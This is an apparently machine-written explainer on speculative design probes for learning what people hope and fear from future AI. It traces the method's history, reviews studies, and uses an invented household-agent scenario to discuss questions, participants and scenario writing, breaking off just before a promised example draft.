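# Speculative design probes for finding out what people hope and fear from future AI: how the method works and how far its results can be trusted

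## What a speculative design probe is and where the method comes from

A speculative design probe is a research method in which researchers present people with an imagined future, usually one containing a technology that does not exist yet, and record how they respond. The future can be presented as a written story, a film, a letter, a mock-up of a product or just a question set in a named year. The aim is to learn what people hope and fear from a technology before it arrives, and in recent years that technology has most often been some kind of AI. The method grew out of interview research and art-school design, two traditions whose practitioners disagreed about what the answers are for.

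Take an invented study of a household AI agent, a program that manages a family's money, medical appointments and messages. The researcher gives each participant a card with this text:

> It is a Tuesday in March 2036. Overnight, the agent that looks after your household moved £400 out of savings to pay a dental bill, booked your next check-up and wrote to tell your sister you can't come on Sunday. You find out at breakfast. What do you do next?

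One invented participant, a retired bus driver who cares for his wife, writes, "Finish my tea. That's three phone calls I don't have to make." Another, a nurse in her thirties, doesn't object to the payment or the check-up, but writes, "It wrote to my sister as if it was me. I'd ring her before I did anything else."

A survey question asking people to rate their comfort with AI in the home from one to five would have reduced these answers to a high number and a lower one. The probe is attractive because it also records that the nurse objects only to the message. But the same card shows the method's weakness. The researcher decided that the agent would act overnight and without asking, so the nurse may be reacting partly to the agent and partly to how the researcher wrote the story.

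The card is a probe, any material that a researcher gives participants to draw out responses. Its text is a scenario, a short description of one possible future situation. The text is also an imagined-year prompt because it asks people to picture life in a stated year. An imagined-year prompt can also have no scenario, as in "Describe an ordinary morning in 2036." Speculative design is the wider practice of making objects, images or stories from a possible future to prompt thought and debate, with no product to sell. Design fiction is speculative design in which the invented technology appears inside a story world. A week of the nurse's diary, written by the researcher and featuring the agent on most days, would be design fiction.

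Published papers use these terms much more loosely. In *Let's Talk Futures*, a review of research on human–computer interaction (HCI), Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) associate speculative design with "what if" questions, design fiction with storytelling, and critical design with work intended to cause controversy. The "what if" questions can involve improbable futures as long as people can learn something from them. But in *How HCI Integrates Speculative Thinking to Envision Futures*, Zhu, Chao and Fu (2024) sorted 68 HCI papers by the theories they mention, and the largest group, 27 papers, mentioned all three labels. To find out what a given study did, a reader has to look at what its participants saw and what they had to do.

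### The line from social research

Researchers were systematically asking people about their hopes and fears decades before the design tradition began. *The Pattern of Human Concerns* (1965), by the American psychologist and pollster Hadley Cantril, used interviews from more than a dozen countries. Interviewers asked open questions about people's hopes for the future, and then about their worries. They then showed each person a picture of a ladder, with the top rung standing for the best life that person could imagine and the bottom rung for the worst. The person chose a rung for their life at present, five years earlier and five years ahead.

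Cantril's procedure already had two features that a good probe needs. Interviewers asked about hopes and fears separately, so respondents didn't have to combine them into one overall feeling. They also asked which rung people expected to be on in five years, which recorded expectations separately from hopes and fears. But the interviews included no scenario, so respondents had to imagine the whole future themselves, and most of them described their health, family and money.

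The ten-nation study *Images of the World in the Year 2000* (1976) introduced the use of a named year. Its researchers began asking people in the late 1960s, most of them in Europe, what the world would be like in 2000. The study used the imagined-year prompt in a survey, with a horizon (the distance between the present and the imagined future) of about thirty years. Naming a year gives every respondent the same horizon, without which a comparison between countries would mean little.

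Robert Textor, an anthropologist at Stanford, turned the same concerns into a long interview. Textor's *Handbook on Ethnographic Futures Research* (1980) describes the method as "essentially ethnography adapted to the needs and constraints of Futures Research" and dates its first use to 1977. Ethnography is the study of a culture through close observation of its members and long conversation with them. Textor's interview is semi-structured, with fixed topics and free follow-up questions. The interviewer asks each person for an optimistic scenario, a pessimistic one and the one they think most probable. *Exploring Ethnofutures* (2023), a talk from EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in industry, places the method among the forerunners of present-day futures research.

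The reason for asking three times is clearest in a later formulation by Textor, which Stuart Candy and Kelly Kornet quote in *Turning Foresight Inside Out* (*Journal of Futures Studies*, 2019). An interviewer who asks only what will happen learns only what people think is likely. Textor's interviewer also asks which changes they want and which they fear. The retired bus driver might want the household agent, expect that only richer families will get a good one, and fear that the council will cut his wife's care visits once he has it. No single question would bring out all three. A study therefore has to separate what people can picture (imagination), what they think likely (expectation) and what they want (preference).

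Textor's interviews are evidence about the present. *Little Dramas Everywhere* (English-Lueck, Ladner and Sherman, 2021) explains his thinking that people build futures out of the cultural patterns they already have, so a researcher who records their talk about the future gets a glimpse of those patterns. The bus driver's fear about care visits is good evidence of how he sees the council now, but very weak evidence of what councils will do in 2036. The method never became famous, but it survived. An ethnographer at the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, said it underlies much of the work that she and her fellow ethnographers do there.

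### The line from design

The word "probe" comes from the Presence Project, which the European Union funded in the late 1990s to look for technologies that would give older people a larger part in the life of their communities. *Cultural Probes* (Gaver, Dunne and Pacenti, 1999) describes what three of the project's designers took to groups of older people in a district of Oslo; in the Bijlmer, a large planned estate near Amsterdam; and in Peccioli, a village outside Pisa.

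The researchers brought clear blue plastic envelopes, each containing eight to ten postcards with questions on the back, such as "What do you dislike about Peccioli?", and about seven maps to mark up. The envelopes also held a disposable camera with a list of things to photograph, such as "something boring", an album for telling one's life story in six to ten pictures, and a diary for recording a week of television, radio and telephone calls. People posted the pieces back separately over the following weeks.

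Almost nothing in the envelope concerned the future. The closest thing to a speculative item was a map headed "if Peccioli were New York", with stickers of subjects ranging from the Statue of Liberty to people injecting drugs. Hopes and fears came up elsewhere in the project. According to *Design and Elders: The Presence Project*, the social scientist Sidsel Bjornby ran "dreams and dreads" workshops with the older people in Oslo, and the wider team also used focus groups and questionnaires, so the designers who handed out the envelopes did not rely on them alone.

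The use of imagined technology came from Tony Dunne, one of the three designers, and his collaborator Fiona Raby, who had helped make the probe materials. According to Zhu and colleagues, Dunne and Raby introduced "critical design" in the mid-1990s and popularized "speculative design" with their 2013 book *Speculative Everything*, which treats design as a way to question possible technological futures. Zhu and colleagues date the term "design fiction" to 2005, when the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling used it, and credit Julian Bleecker with promoting it from 2009 as a tool for exploring how new technologies affect a society.

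This changed what people were responding to. An older woman in Peccioli answered questions about her own village, on which she was the authority. A visitor looking at a speculative object responds to something a designer made up and may not have thought through. Sanchez and colleagues complain that HCI researchers seldom examine whether their far-future scenarios are plausible, and skip the steps that could lead to them. The household card has this fault. It leaves out who pays if the agent makes a mistake and how families came to hand over their bank accounts, and each participant will silently fill those gaps differently.

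Some later projects combine the two lines of work. Candy and Kornet describe one in which Kornet interviewed environmental activists from communities beside heavy industry, such as the petrochemical district near Sarnia, Ontario, using Textor's questions about hoped-for, feared and expected futures. She then turned the futures they described into objects that other people could debate, showed them at a small exhibition in Toronto, and collected responses from some of the activists and from the public. In most speculative design the designer imagines the future and the audience reacts to it, but in this project the activists supplied the ideas.

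### Inspiration or data

One heading in Gaver and colleagues' article reads "Inspiration, not Information", and they write that the probes "were not designed to be analyzed". They went straight from what participants sent back to design proposals, without writing a summary. They proposed three designs: a network of displays through which older people in the Bijlmer could make their values known to their neighbours, screens in cafés and trams showing questions from the Oslo group, and a kind of radio for Peccioli that would carry the sounds of the countryside.

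The designers interpreted the response rates differently from how a survey researcher would. The Oslo group returned nearly everything, the Bijlmer group a little over half, and the Peccioli group less than half. The designers took the last figure as a sign that people in Peccioli were well-meaning but happily distracted by their daily lives, and they designed for that. This inference is very weak, since people fail to post things back for many reasons. It still worked well as a starting point for design, because the next step was to show the villagers a proposal and see what they thought of it.

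There are methodological as well as artistic reasons for leaving the answers unanalysed. Gaver's team thought that official-looking questionnaires would make them seem like doctors, diagnosing problems and prescribing technology. People asked direct questions also tend to answer in the categories that the researcher started with. A summary of forty returns describes an average person who may resemble none of the forty, and it leaves out the odd reply that would have changed the design. *How HCI Interprets the Probes* (Boehner, Vertesi and colleagues, 2007) quotes a later statement in which the originators explain that they confused their volunteers and themselves on purpose, to stop themselves "from believing that we can look into their heads". The evidence that this produced real understanding is weak, however. The best that Gaver's team offer is that the older people recognised themselves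 in the proposals and discussed them without any breakdown in the conversation, but polite hosts might have responded the same way to proposals that didn't fit them.

Boehner and colleagues examined about 90 papers that mention probes and found that most use them to collect data anyway, whether to establish what users need, get feedback on a product, or supplement interviews. Some researchers checked whether two people would interpret the same returned material in the same way, and others went back to ask participants what they had meant.

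Researchers had reasons to use probes to collect data as well as for inspiration. *Software Co-design with Older People* adapted the envelopes to obtain "design data" because its participants' feelings called for sympathetic methods, and it added diaries, dictaphones and a questionnaire. A person who fills in a diary alone also decides what to leave out, which matters when the subject is illness or money. The strongest reason applies to probes about AI in particular. Researchers who use these probes only for inspiration can't support a claim to a government or a company that people fear agents that write messages in their name. Somebody will ask how many people said so, which people they were, and who decided that their answers meant that.

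Boehner and colleagues doubt that the answers can be relied on in this way. They argue that statistics give personal, fragmentary replies a numerical interpretation without making them any less fragmentary. They also found that many papers describe the contents of the packet and the finished design without explaining how one led to the other, which is a failing on either view of the method. The four of them admit that they never agreed on the merits of probes.

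Much of the disagreement can be settled by asking what a study claims. A design team looking for ideas can use the nurse's answer however it likes, and one such answer is enough. A study that reports what the public hopes or fears makes a claim about people who never saw the card, so it has to meet the ordinary standards of social research, including a defensible sample and an interpretation of the answers that someone else can check. The designers were still right that no sample size changes the fact that every answer is a response to a particular object, made by a person with particular tastes and assumptions. Even a thousand replies to the household card would all be responses to an agent that acts overnight without asking.

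### How widely researchers use it

The best count comes from Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that use scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Of the 59 papers they kept from 555 records, 33 mainly call their method "speculative design" and 19 call it "scenario-based". They sorted the papers by main purpose and by four levels of participant control.

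| Main purpose | Papers | Share | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather people's needs and values | 22 | 37% | What older adults expect of a voice assistant that gives health information |
| Empower marginalised groups to imagine technology | 12 | 20% | Young Black adults designing the futures they want |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 | 17% | The television series *Black Mirror* in computer science teaching |
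| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 | 17% | A role-playing game in which developers look for security threats |
| Explore perceptions of a novel technology | 5 | 8% | A microchip-based contraceptive implant |

The largest group of papers treats responses as information about the people who gave them, so in computing at least, the most common position in the old dispute is that responses are data. AI is the subject of 12 of the 22 papers in that group. Across the whole review, 21 papers are mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

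Barnett and colleagues count an average of two papers a year from 2015 to 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, too late to explain that year's 11 papers. All five papers on virtual and augmented reality also date from 2022 or later, so interest in the method seems to have risen across several technologies at once, with AI then taking the largest share.

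These figures cover only one publisher's library. Barnett and colleagues point out that they excluded social science, futures studies, ethics and law, where scenario work is common, along with everything not in English and 167 records that were not full research articles. Two people judged which papers belonged, and others might have chosen differently. The search terms included "speculative design" and "speculative fiction" but neither "design fiction" nor "probe", so the review could have missed relevant work on probes. Work in Textor's tradition was unlikely to appear because anthropologists and futures researchers mostly publish it elsewhere. The review also doesn't adjust for the total number of papers the ACM published each year, so some of the rise may reflect a growing library, though a jump from two papers a year to 15 is probably too large for that to be the main cause.

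## Choosing the question and the participants

Before writing the card about the household agent, the researcher has to decide what kind of answers to collect and from whom. A vague question, such as "What would life with a household agent be like?", lets participants decide what kind of answer to give. Their answers will mix what they imagine, what they expect and what they want, and the researcher often cannot tell which is which.

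### Three questions about one agent

The table gives three versions of the question, with invented answers from the nurse who objected to the message to her sister.

| What the question asks for | Wording | The nurse's answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | "Describe a day in 2036 in a home where an agent handles the money, the medical appointments and the messages." | "It sees from my bank card that I'm drinking more, books me in with the GP and tells my sister to keep an eye on me." |
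| Expectation | "What do you think an agent will actually be doing in your home in 2036?" | "Paying the gas bill. I can't see our surgery letting it book anything." |
| Preference | "If it were up to you, what would an agent do in your home in 2036, and what would it leave alone?" | "Book the appointments. I spend half my day off on hold. It can leave my sister alone." |

The three answers are consistent. She can picture the agent spying on her, she expects it to do little more than a direct debit does, and she wants the one service she thinks her surgery will refuse. But a researcher who asked only the first question would report a fear of surveillance, and one who asked only the third would report demand for automatic booking.

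The right question depends on what the study is for. A team looking for harms that its engineers have missed needs to know what people can imagine going wrong, and an unlikely story may be as useful as a likely one. A regulator deciding which actions an agent must ask permission for needs to know what people would prefer. Expectations matter because people act on them. A school-leaver who expects agents to do all the bookkeeping by 2036 may not train as a bookkeeper, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

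Futures researchers divide scenarios in a similar way. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2006 typology that separates predictive scenarios (what will happen), explorative ones (what can happen) and normative ones (how to reach a particular target). The first two correspond fairly well to expectation and imagination. A normative scenario, however, starts from a target someone has already chosen, so a researcher building one has to ask people about their preferences first or use their own.

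### Best, worst and likely futures

A study can ask all three questions if it keeps the answers separate. Hautala and Heino (2023), in *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, did something close to this. Between autumn 2018 and summer 2019, they interviewed 35 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. Twenty-six worked on AI, mostly in companies, and nine studied or researched robotics at universities. The interviews covered the best and worst futures each person could imagine and the one they thought likely. Hautala and Heino then drew a line for each person from best to worst, marked the likely future on it, and sorted the 35 lines into three groups.

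In the first group's best future, AI does the dull work and people have time for their families. In its worst, AI enslaves humanity or wipes it out. The second group's answers were more specific. At best, people and AI would together improve health care and food production, and at worst, inequality would grow and everyone would depend on systems that can fail. The third group talked about the economy, hoping for well-regulated AI and a fair division of resources, and fearing that a few corporations would own the data and run everything.

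The participants whose worst future was AI destroying humanity expected the likely future to be close to their best one. Those whose worst future was corporate rule expected the likely future to be close to their worst, and the remaining group expected a mixture. An interviewer who had asked only about the worst future would have mistaken the most hopeful group for the most frightened.

Hautala and Heino suggest that this group may be hopeful because it can imagine such a terrible alternative. A simpler explanation is that these people described their futures vaguely and saw extinction as remote, whereas the third group described something it thought had already begun. Many of the practitioners worked for small companies or universities and felt powerless against the large corporations. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right. The two researchers drew up the groups themselves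 after reading the answers, and the position of the likely future in each group is an average.

What people wanted and what they expected also differed within a single interview. A coder at a company in Singapore wanted AI that would help people to live in a better world, but didn't think it would happen because developers put commerce before ethics: "My heart says yes, but my brain says no." If the interviewer had asked only for an overall attitude to AI, the answer would have left out either the hope or the expectation.

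In another interview, the founder of a Finnish company opposed the concentration of markets in a few hands, then said that the best outcome for his own firm would be for Google or another company to buy it. Researchers asking about preferences therefore have to specify whose benefit they mean. The retired bus driver might want the household agent for himself and his wife, but still prefer a country where councils couldn't use such agents as a reason to cut care visits.

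The expectations are still not good forecasts. Most interviewees thought that AI as intelligent as a human would come, but their estimates of when ranged from 15 to 300 years. They also failed to foresee how fast AI would progress or how widely people would use tools such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only three or four years later. Hautala and Heino attribute this partly to the interviewees' distance from the companies with the most data. The interviewees build AI for a living, so their errors are one more reason to read expectations as Textor did, as evidence about the people who hold them.

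The sample shaped the findings too. The researchers recruited their interviewees through AI events and networks, and only six of the 35 were women. Unsurprisingly, people who build AI at small firms talk about the power of large ones. A nurse or a bus driver may never have thought about who owns the training data, and may worry about things that wouldn't occur to a coder.

### How much the participants decide

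The researcher also has to choose how much of the imagined future participants can change. Barnett and colleagues sorted the 59 papers in their review by four levels of participation in AI design, taken from a 2023 paper by Delgado and colleagues.

| Level | What participants do | Papers | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, rate or comment on futures that others have fixed | 21 | Experts in 19 papers, experts and non-experts together in 2 |
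| Include | Alter futures that the researchers began | 13 | Experts in 3, non-experts in 2, both together in 6, large language models in 2 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the futures, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Experts in 5, non-experts in 5, both together in 7 |
| Own | Design the futures and have authority over the outcome | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |

In the other three papers, the authors wrote and judged the scenarios alone. "Expert" here means anyone with a professional background in the technology or in the field where people will use it, so the nurse would probably count as an expert on a hospital system, but not on an agent that pays her gas bill.

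The household card as written only consults people. The nurse can object to the message to her sister, but she can't change the story so that the agent asks her first. Letting her rewrite the card would move the study up to "include". In one study at that level, researchers gave social housing tenants a future they had proposed for smart devices, and let the tenants adapt it and work out what it would mean in their own homes. In a study at the "own" level, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities in groups and discussed what technology they would want there, while the researchers helped run the discussion.

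The fourth level is not the best for every purpose. When each participant writes a different future, the researcher learns more about what matters to each of them but loses the ability to compare their answers. If the nurse's agent asks permission and the bus driver's doesn't, her contentment and his anger are weak evidence of how the two of them differ. A fixed scenario gives everyone the same thing to react to, which is a good reason to use one in a survey, but the scenario's author decides what that thing is. Barnett and colleagues found that papers whose main purpose was to gather people's needs and values tended to use consultation, so much of what computing researchers know about people's wishes comes from reactions to futures that experts wrote.

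### Whose future the scenario shows

Critics of speculative design have objected to this for years. Barnett and colleagues quote Harrington and Dillahunt, who wrote in 2021 that marginalised people hardly ever appear in popular design fictions and that "the needs of white affluent citizens from financially-wealthy countries are at the center". Also in 2021, Bray and Harrington addressed the same problem in the making of speculative design probes. They drew on Afrofuturism, which uses science fiction, art and music to imagine the future of people of African descent, and worked with young people, especially Black and Latino ones, on futures of their own.

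The objection is about measurement as well as fairness, as the household card shows. The card assumes a family with £400 to spare, a dentist who has appointments and a bank account that one person controls. Someone who lives from one week's wages to the next will read the overnight payment as a disaster, or as a story about other people. The researcher might then record a fear of AI when the answer was about having no savings.

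The usual reply is that participants can write the futures themselves, as the young Black adults in Harrington and Dillahunt's own study did. Three recent studies suggest this helps, but less than supporters might hope.

For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) asked 76 laypeople to work out a desirable future with generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images and sound. Thirty took part in Nigeria and 23 each in Germany and Japan. The workshops, held in July and August 2024, lasted six hours, or three and a half in Japan. Participants worked in 14 small groups, each of which chose education, public services or the arts and received a "what if" question about it. They wrote possible consequences on sticky notes, then the consequences of those consequences, and voted on which to discuss. They rated how probable and how serious each of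 these was. They then agreed on an aim for society and worked backwards to the measures that would achieve it. The procedure thus recorded what participants imagined, what they expected and what they wanted at separate steps.

The answers differed between countries in ways that someone writing a scenario in Germany could easily have missed. All five Nigerian groups chose education, and all five wanted more people to know about generative AI and use it, which no group elsewhere asked for. Participants in Japan and Germany discussed access to AI mainly in terms of whether people would have the skills to use it, whereas the Nigerians also raised the price of the tools and the reliability of internet connections. When asked which institutions they would trust most to make AI safe, 72% of the Nigerian participants named the companies that develop it, while German and Japanese participants most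 often named an international safety institute run by experts. These aren't national figures, because so few people took part in each country, and Hohendanner and colleagues don't present them as such.

The participants filled in the future themselves, but the researchers set the question, which for education was "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" All 14 groups included generative AI in their desirable future, although the worksheet included a note that they could leave it out. Hohendanner and colleagues call this noteworthy, but it is weak evidence that the public wants generative AI, because by the time the groups chose an aim, they had used the technology to make a greeting card and had spent much of the session on the consequences of a world that had adopted it. The organisers also encouraged scepticism, though, with cards that described known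 risks and listed critical questions about them.

Recruitment probably mattered at least as much. The organisers advertised through local communities and chose from the volunteers so that each group had a mix of genders, ages and levels of AI knowledge. The groups were varied, but only among people willing to spend hours discussing AI. Participants arrived with fairly positive attitudes to AI, and 54 of the 76 had a bachelor's degree. Futures written by participants can still reflect affluent people's views if most of the participants are graduates.

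Researchers may also have good reason to write part of the future themselves. In *How Far I'll Go*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people with visual impairments in South Korea about their lives and their use of conversational AI. They used those interviews, and advice from three experts and a novelist, to write two audio conversations between a blind person and an AI, set ten years in the future. In one, the AI guides its user around an art museum in Paris, and in the other it helps a policy planner prepare and give a presentation. The scenes are mostly positive, but because participants had worried about relying on AI too much, the researchers had the museum guide try to talk its user out of bringing friends on the next trip.

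The same 14 people then listened to the recordings, and many went well beyond what they had heard. One woman with a barista certificate had never looked for that work because she couldn't do it without a sighted person beside her, but she now pictured herself making coffee and desserts. A man in his sixties or older went back to a childhood dream of becoming a prosecutor. Half the group were massage therapists, the most common of the few jobs open to blind people in South Korea. One had barely imagined doing anything else and would "never let [themselves] expect more".

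That remark seriously weakens the case for simply giving participants a blank page. This person's low expectations had limited what they could imagine, and probably what they allowed themselves to want. Given a blank page, they might have described a future little better than the present, and the researcher might have wrongly concluded that they wanted nothing more. A scenario that shows a blind policy planner at work at least shows people another possibility.

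A probe's subject matter also steers participants. Choi and colleagues accept that their recordings, which dealt with travel and work, limited the futures that participants discussed. Participants talked a lot about jobs and journeys, probably in part because of the interview questions. Interviewers asked what job people would have if they could pursue the one they wanted "with the support of CAI" (conversational AI), and what they would do if they could move around freely. The question about work presupposes that the AI is useful and that the person wants its help. Since everyone heard the recordings, the study can't show how much of the participants' hope came from them.

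Participants didn't accept everything in the recordings, which were set in an imagined society where discrimination had become rare. The woman with the barista certificate said that even if an AI let her travel alone, strangers might still ask why a visually impaired person was outside at all.

In the third study, few participants responded when asked to imagine future devices. Rautela, Swain and Vasudevan (2026), in *Participatory Design for Assistive Mobility in Indian Homes, Grounded in Lived Experience*, worked with 22 people in and around New Delhi who had leg impairments. The study was about mobility aids rather than AI, but it is a useful test of whether people will write about the future when a researcher asks them to. Sixteen participants received a booklet in Hindi and English, with pens and stickers. Ten worked actively on the pages about home layout, which had photographs of kitchens,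 steps and shelves, and marked the heights they wanted for counters and shelves. Four responded to the pages about existing devices, and only two to the pages about imagined ones. Even those responses were mostly about cost, availability and whether the device would work. One person filled in just two pages and had no comments on future technologies.

Rautela and colleagues suggest that long experience of constraint and dependence makes it hard to propose alternatives, and that a format based on writing made it harder. Some direct evidence supports the second explanation. A sketch of a low, home-made mobility device led people to ask aloud how they could use and adapt it, but nobody wrote or drew anything in response. The order of the booklet may also have mattered, since the imagined devices came at the end, after more than a dozen pages of other material. This small pilot shows that a researcher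 can offer people the chance to write about the future and get almost nothing back, but it doesn't show that people with disabilities in India are unwilling to imagine it.

The participants did have hopes. In the same study, six people at a community health centre answered ordinary interview questions, including one about what they needed and wanted. One woman seldom went into the kitchen because her family thought it would be too much for her. She had followed baking content online and said she would like to bake. The interviewer learned of this preference about the future without naming a year or showing her an invented device.

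### Recruiting for the household study

These results favour a middle course for the household agent. The researcher first asks a few people how they handle money, appointments and messages at home now, and who does what for whom, then bases the card on those conversations. Participants can then change the card, in speech or in writing. Basing scenarios on what a community does and says is already fairly common. Barnett and colleagues found it in 19 of the 59 papers they examined.

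The invented study recruits 24 people. Eight manage money or appointments for someone else, eight rely on someone else to manage theirs, and eight have no savings. This group should reveal most of the assumptions in the card that don't fit many people's lives, but it is too small to show how common a view is. The advertisement says "Who does the paperwork in your home?" and doesn't mention AI until the second paragraph, because "Help us imagine the future of AI" would mainly attract people who already enjoy the subject. Sessions last an hour, take place in the evening or by telephone, and pay enough to cover a babysitter.

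Each person answers the expectation question once and the preference question twice, first for their own home and then for the country. Everyone responds to the original card before changing anything, so that the researcher has a set of answers to the same story. One invented participant, a cleaner who lives from week to week, says of the original, "I'd think I'd been robbed." She then crosses out "£400 out of savings" and writes "£40 that was for the electric". She says that in this new version the agent can pay what it likes on a Friday, when her wages come in, but has to ask her on any other day.

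## Writing the scenario and choosing its form

The cleaner's crossing-out justifies treating the first few sessions as a trial and rewriting the card. The researcher has to decide which capability to show, whose life it enters, how much detail to give, whether things go well or badly, and what to leave open. It helps to make these choices in that order and pick the form last, because the same story can usually be told on a card, in a letter or on video.

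### What the technology does, and to whom

A short card has room for about three of the hundred things a household agent might do. *A Fieldwork of the Future with User Enactments* (Odom, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2012) describes how design teams at Carnegie Mellon University narrowed down similar lists. A team would come up with about 100 ideas and cut them to about ten, keeping those that met a need it had seen in fieldwork, raised an important issue and looked possible to act out. It then wrote these up as prose scenes, tried acting them out and cut the list again. The team also included some ideas it thought went too far, to check whether people would object.

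Experienced designers sometimes misjudge which capability people will find sensitive. In one scene, a researcher speaking as a "smart home" tells a parent at the end of a long day that they have worked hard and deserve a glass of wine. The team expected the 18 working parents in the study to find this fake and intrusive, but most of them liked it, apparently because they felt unappreciated. The parents did object when the home offered to help find a neighbour to collect a stranded child, which sounds more useful. Asking neighbours for favours creates obligations, and the parents felt that a home could never handle those. A card should therefore probably show at least one action that its author thinks harmless and one that seems to go too far. On the household card, these are the dental payment and the message to the sister.

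Luria and Candy (2022) provide some evidence on whose life to choose for a scenario in *Letters from the Future*. They interviewed three experts on robots and social agents (machines or programs that interact socially with people), using Textor's questions about wanted, unwanted and expected futures, and turned ideas from each interview into a paper letter. They mailed the letters, one at a time and in random order, to 15 researchers in the field, who answered 13 online questions about each.

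In the letter dated 2031, a school principal complained that the recipient's imaginary child, who had the recipient's real surname, had tried to cheat the algorithm of the school's AI tutor. The 2034 letter came from a company whose agent tracks how well customers live up to their own values. In the 2039 letter, an underground group offered an agent that would protect the home from surveillance, as a guard dog protects it from burglars.

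The school letter worked best. One recipient "felt proud" of the imaginary child for manipulating the system, and another felt sad that the school knew the child only through software. The values letter made people puzzle over their own behaviour: "I was a little confused about why I had signed up". One reader found the 2039 letter too unrealistic, and another thought more about its politics than about the agent. Luria and Candy conclude that the best protagonist is someone close to the reader, because this gives the reader a clear role without requiring them to imagine being a different person.

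They may be right, but the letters differed in too many ways to show it. The school letter also had the nearest date, seemed the most likely, and was the only one about education. Luria and Candy admit this, and also found the answers rather general and predictable. It seems safer to conclude only that readers shouldn't have to explain a decision they would never have made. The school had imposed the tutor, so nobody had to explain why they had bought it. In the household scenario, the bank can supply the agent.

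An agent can also affect two people with different interests in it. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied "manager clones", agents that imitate a particular manager's manner and decisions and can attend meetings in the manager's place. Thirteen managers and 10 workers wrote scenarios together in six two-hour workshops, each of which included both groups. Participants hoped a clone would stand in for an absent manager, pass on information, take over routine work and spread the manager's guidance further. Both groups worried about who would answer for a clone's decisions and whether they themselves would become replaceable. They also feared losing trust, informal contact and some of their sense of belonging.

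A scenario written only for managers might have shown a boss saving an afternoon of work and missed the employee who no longer knows who is replying. In mixed workshops, though, workers may not say everything in front of managers. The researchers also asked people to imagine workplaces that had already widely adopted clones, which left little room to hope that nobody would adopt them. The household agent also affects the sister who gets its message, so the researcher could write a companion card from her side, beginning "Your sister's agent has written to you."

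### How much detail to give

Detail about circumstances is usually more useful than detail about how the technology works. Luria and Candy started building working agents, including a chatbot, but gave up partly because people would have discussed the agent's voice and appearance. In letters, they could show the school, the company and the politics around the agent. Without a working machine, however, some recipients couldn't see what the letters had to do with robots, perhaps because a letter made the agent look like ordinary software.

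A practical rule is to include a fact if readers who guessed it differently would give different answers. The original household card left out two such facts: who pays for mistakes and how the agent got into the bank account. The agent's name, its voice and the model it runs on can probably be left out. Vivid detail should also be used sparingly because it can make a future seem more likely than it is.

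### Good, bad or mixed

*ContraVision* (Mancini, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) reports a study in which a cheerful scenario produced answers that were close to the opposite of cheerful.

The team invented DietMon, a system to help people lose weight. The user wears glasses with hidden cameras that photograph any food the user looks at for more than three seconds, then receives a text message with the calorie count. A microchip in the wrist records sugar and alcohol in the blood and sends the data to the user's doctor. The phone sounds an alert as the user nears the day's limit.

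The researchers worked with a professional crew to make two films of about ten minutes each. Both follow Peter, an overweight businessman in his early forties, through the same six scenes with the same characters: at the doctor's, at breakfast, at an office birthday, outside a bakery, in a bar and at a business dinner. In the positive film he is keen, his wife is impressed, he shows his colleagues how the glasses work, and he loses weight. In the negative film he has doubts from the start. His wife catches him eating a pastry from the fridge, he secretly throws birthday cake in a bin, and he lies about the beeping phone before giving up and overeating in front of a client.

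Sixteen people took part, in four groups of four who already knew each other. Two groups saw the positive film and two saw the negative one. Each person then had an individual interview of about 20 minutes. Questions included "What do you think of Peter?" and whether they would have concerns about using the system themselves. Each group then watched five minutes of interviews with the characters and talked for half an hour. The published results come from the individual interviews, which took place before group members could influence each other.

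| Subject | After the positive film | After the negative film |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Peter is far too trusting of something new | Most think the system trustworthy and say Peter should have stuck with it |
| Peter's character | Opinion divides between admiring his openness and thinking him weak | He is weak and gave up too easily |
| Raised only by this audience | Doubts about cost and false alerts | Tracking of location, the stress of lying, learning about oneself |
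| Raised by both | Loss of control, constant monitoring, security | The same |

In the optimistic film, Peter's enthusiasm made viewers suspicious, and one called him "almost unnaturally relaxed". In the other film, his failure led some viewers to defend the technology and blame him. One reasoned that a microchip that had reached the market must be safe. A company that tested only an optimistic film might have heard little about shame and secrecy, which could easily stop people using a diet monitor. Mancini and colleagues therefore argue that two matched films bring out a wider range of concerns than one.

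That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Using two films also doubled the number of viewers, and sixteen people who all saw the positive film might have raised more concerns than eight did. Only two groups of friends saw each version, so differences between the groups could explain some of the results. The quotations about trusting the system all come from two people. The films also differed in more than Peter's attitude. In the negative one, the DietMon service breaks down while he is eating snacks in the bar, so viewers were judging a less reliable product. His character, the other characters' behaviour and the ending also changed, and nobody can tell which difference produced which answer. The researchers accept that no feasible number of versions would fully separate a technology from the way a film presents it.

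The pairing is still useful for finding concerns, which is what a design team needs, but it is weak evidence of how much tone changes opinion. To measure that, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time and randomly assign many more people.

*Between Lines* (Olson, 2024) used a single tone throughout. Olson made four films of three to six minutes about services that misuse location data and showed them to 11 experts. In one film, an app repeatedly sends a widow past the place where her husband killed himself and shows her advertisements for online therapy. Viewers tended to treat more surveillance as inevitable and often named regulation as the only hope. They may have thought so already. Because no viewer saw a future in which things went better, the study can't show how much of the fatalism came from the films.

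The household study has only 24 participants, too few to split between two versions. A single mixed card suits it better, with one action that most people will probably welcome and another that many won't. The card should describe what happens but not how anyone feels about it. Addressing the reader as "you" also means participants have no character to judge, as they did with Peter for much of the ContraVision interviews.

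### A draft and a rewrite

A well-meaning researcher might write this, with the phrases that steer the reader in bold:

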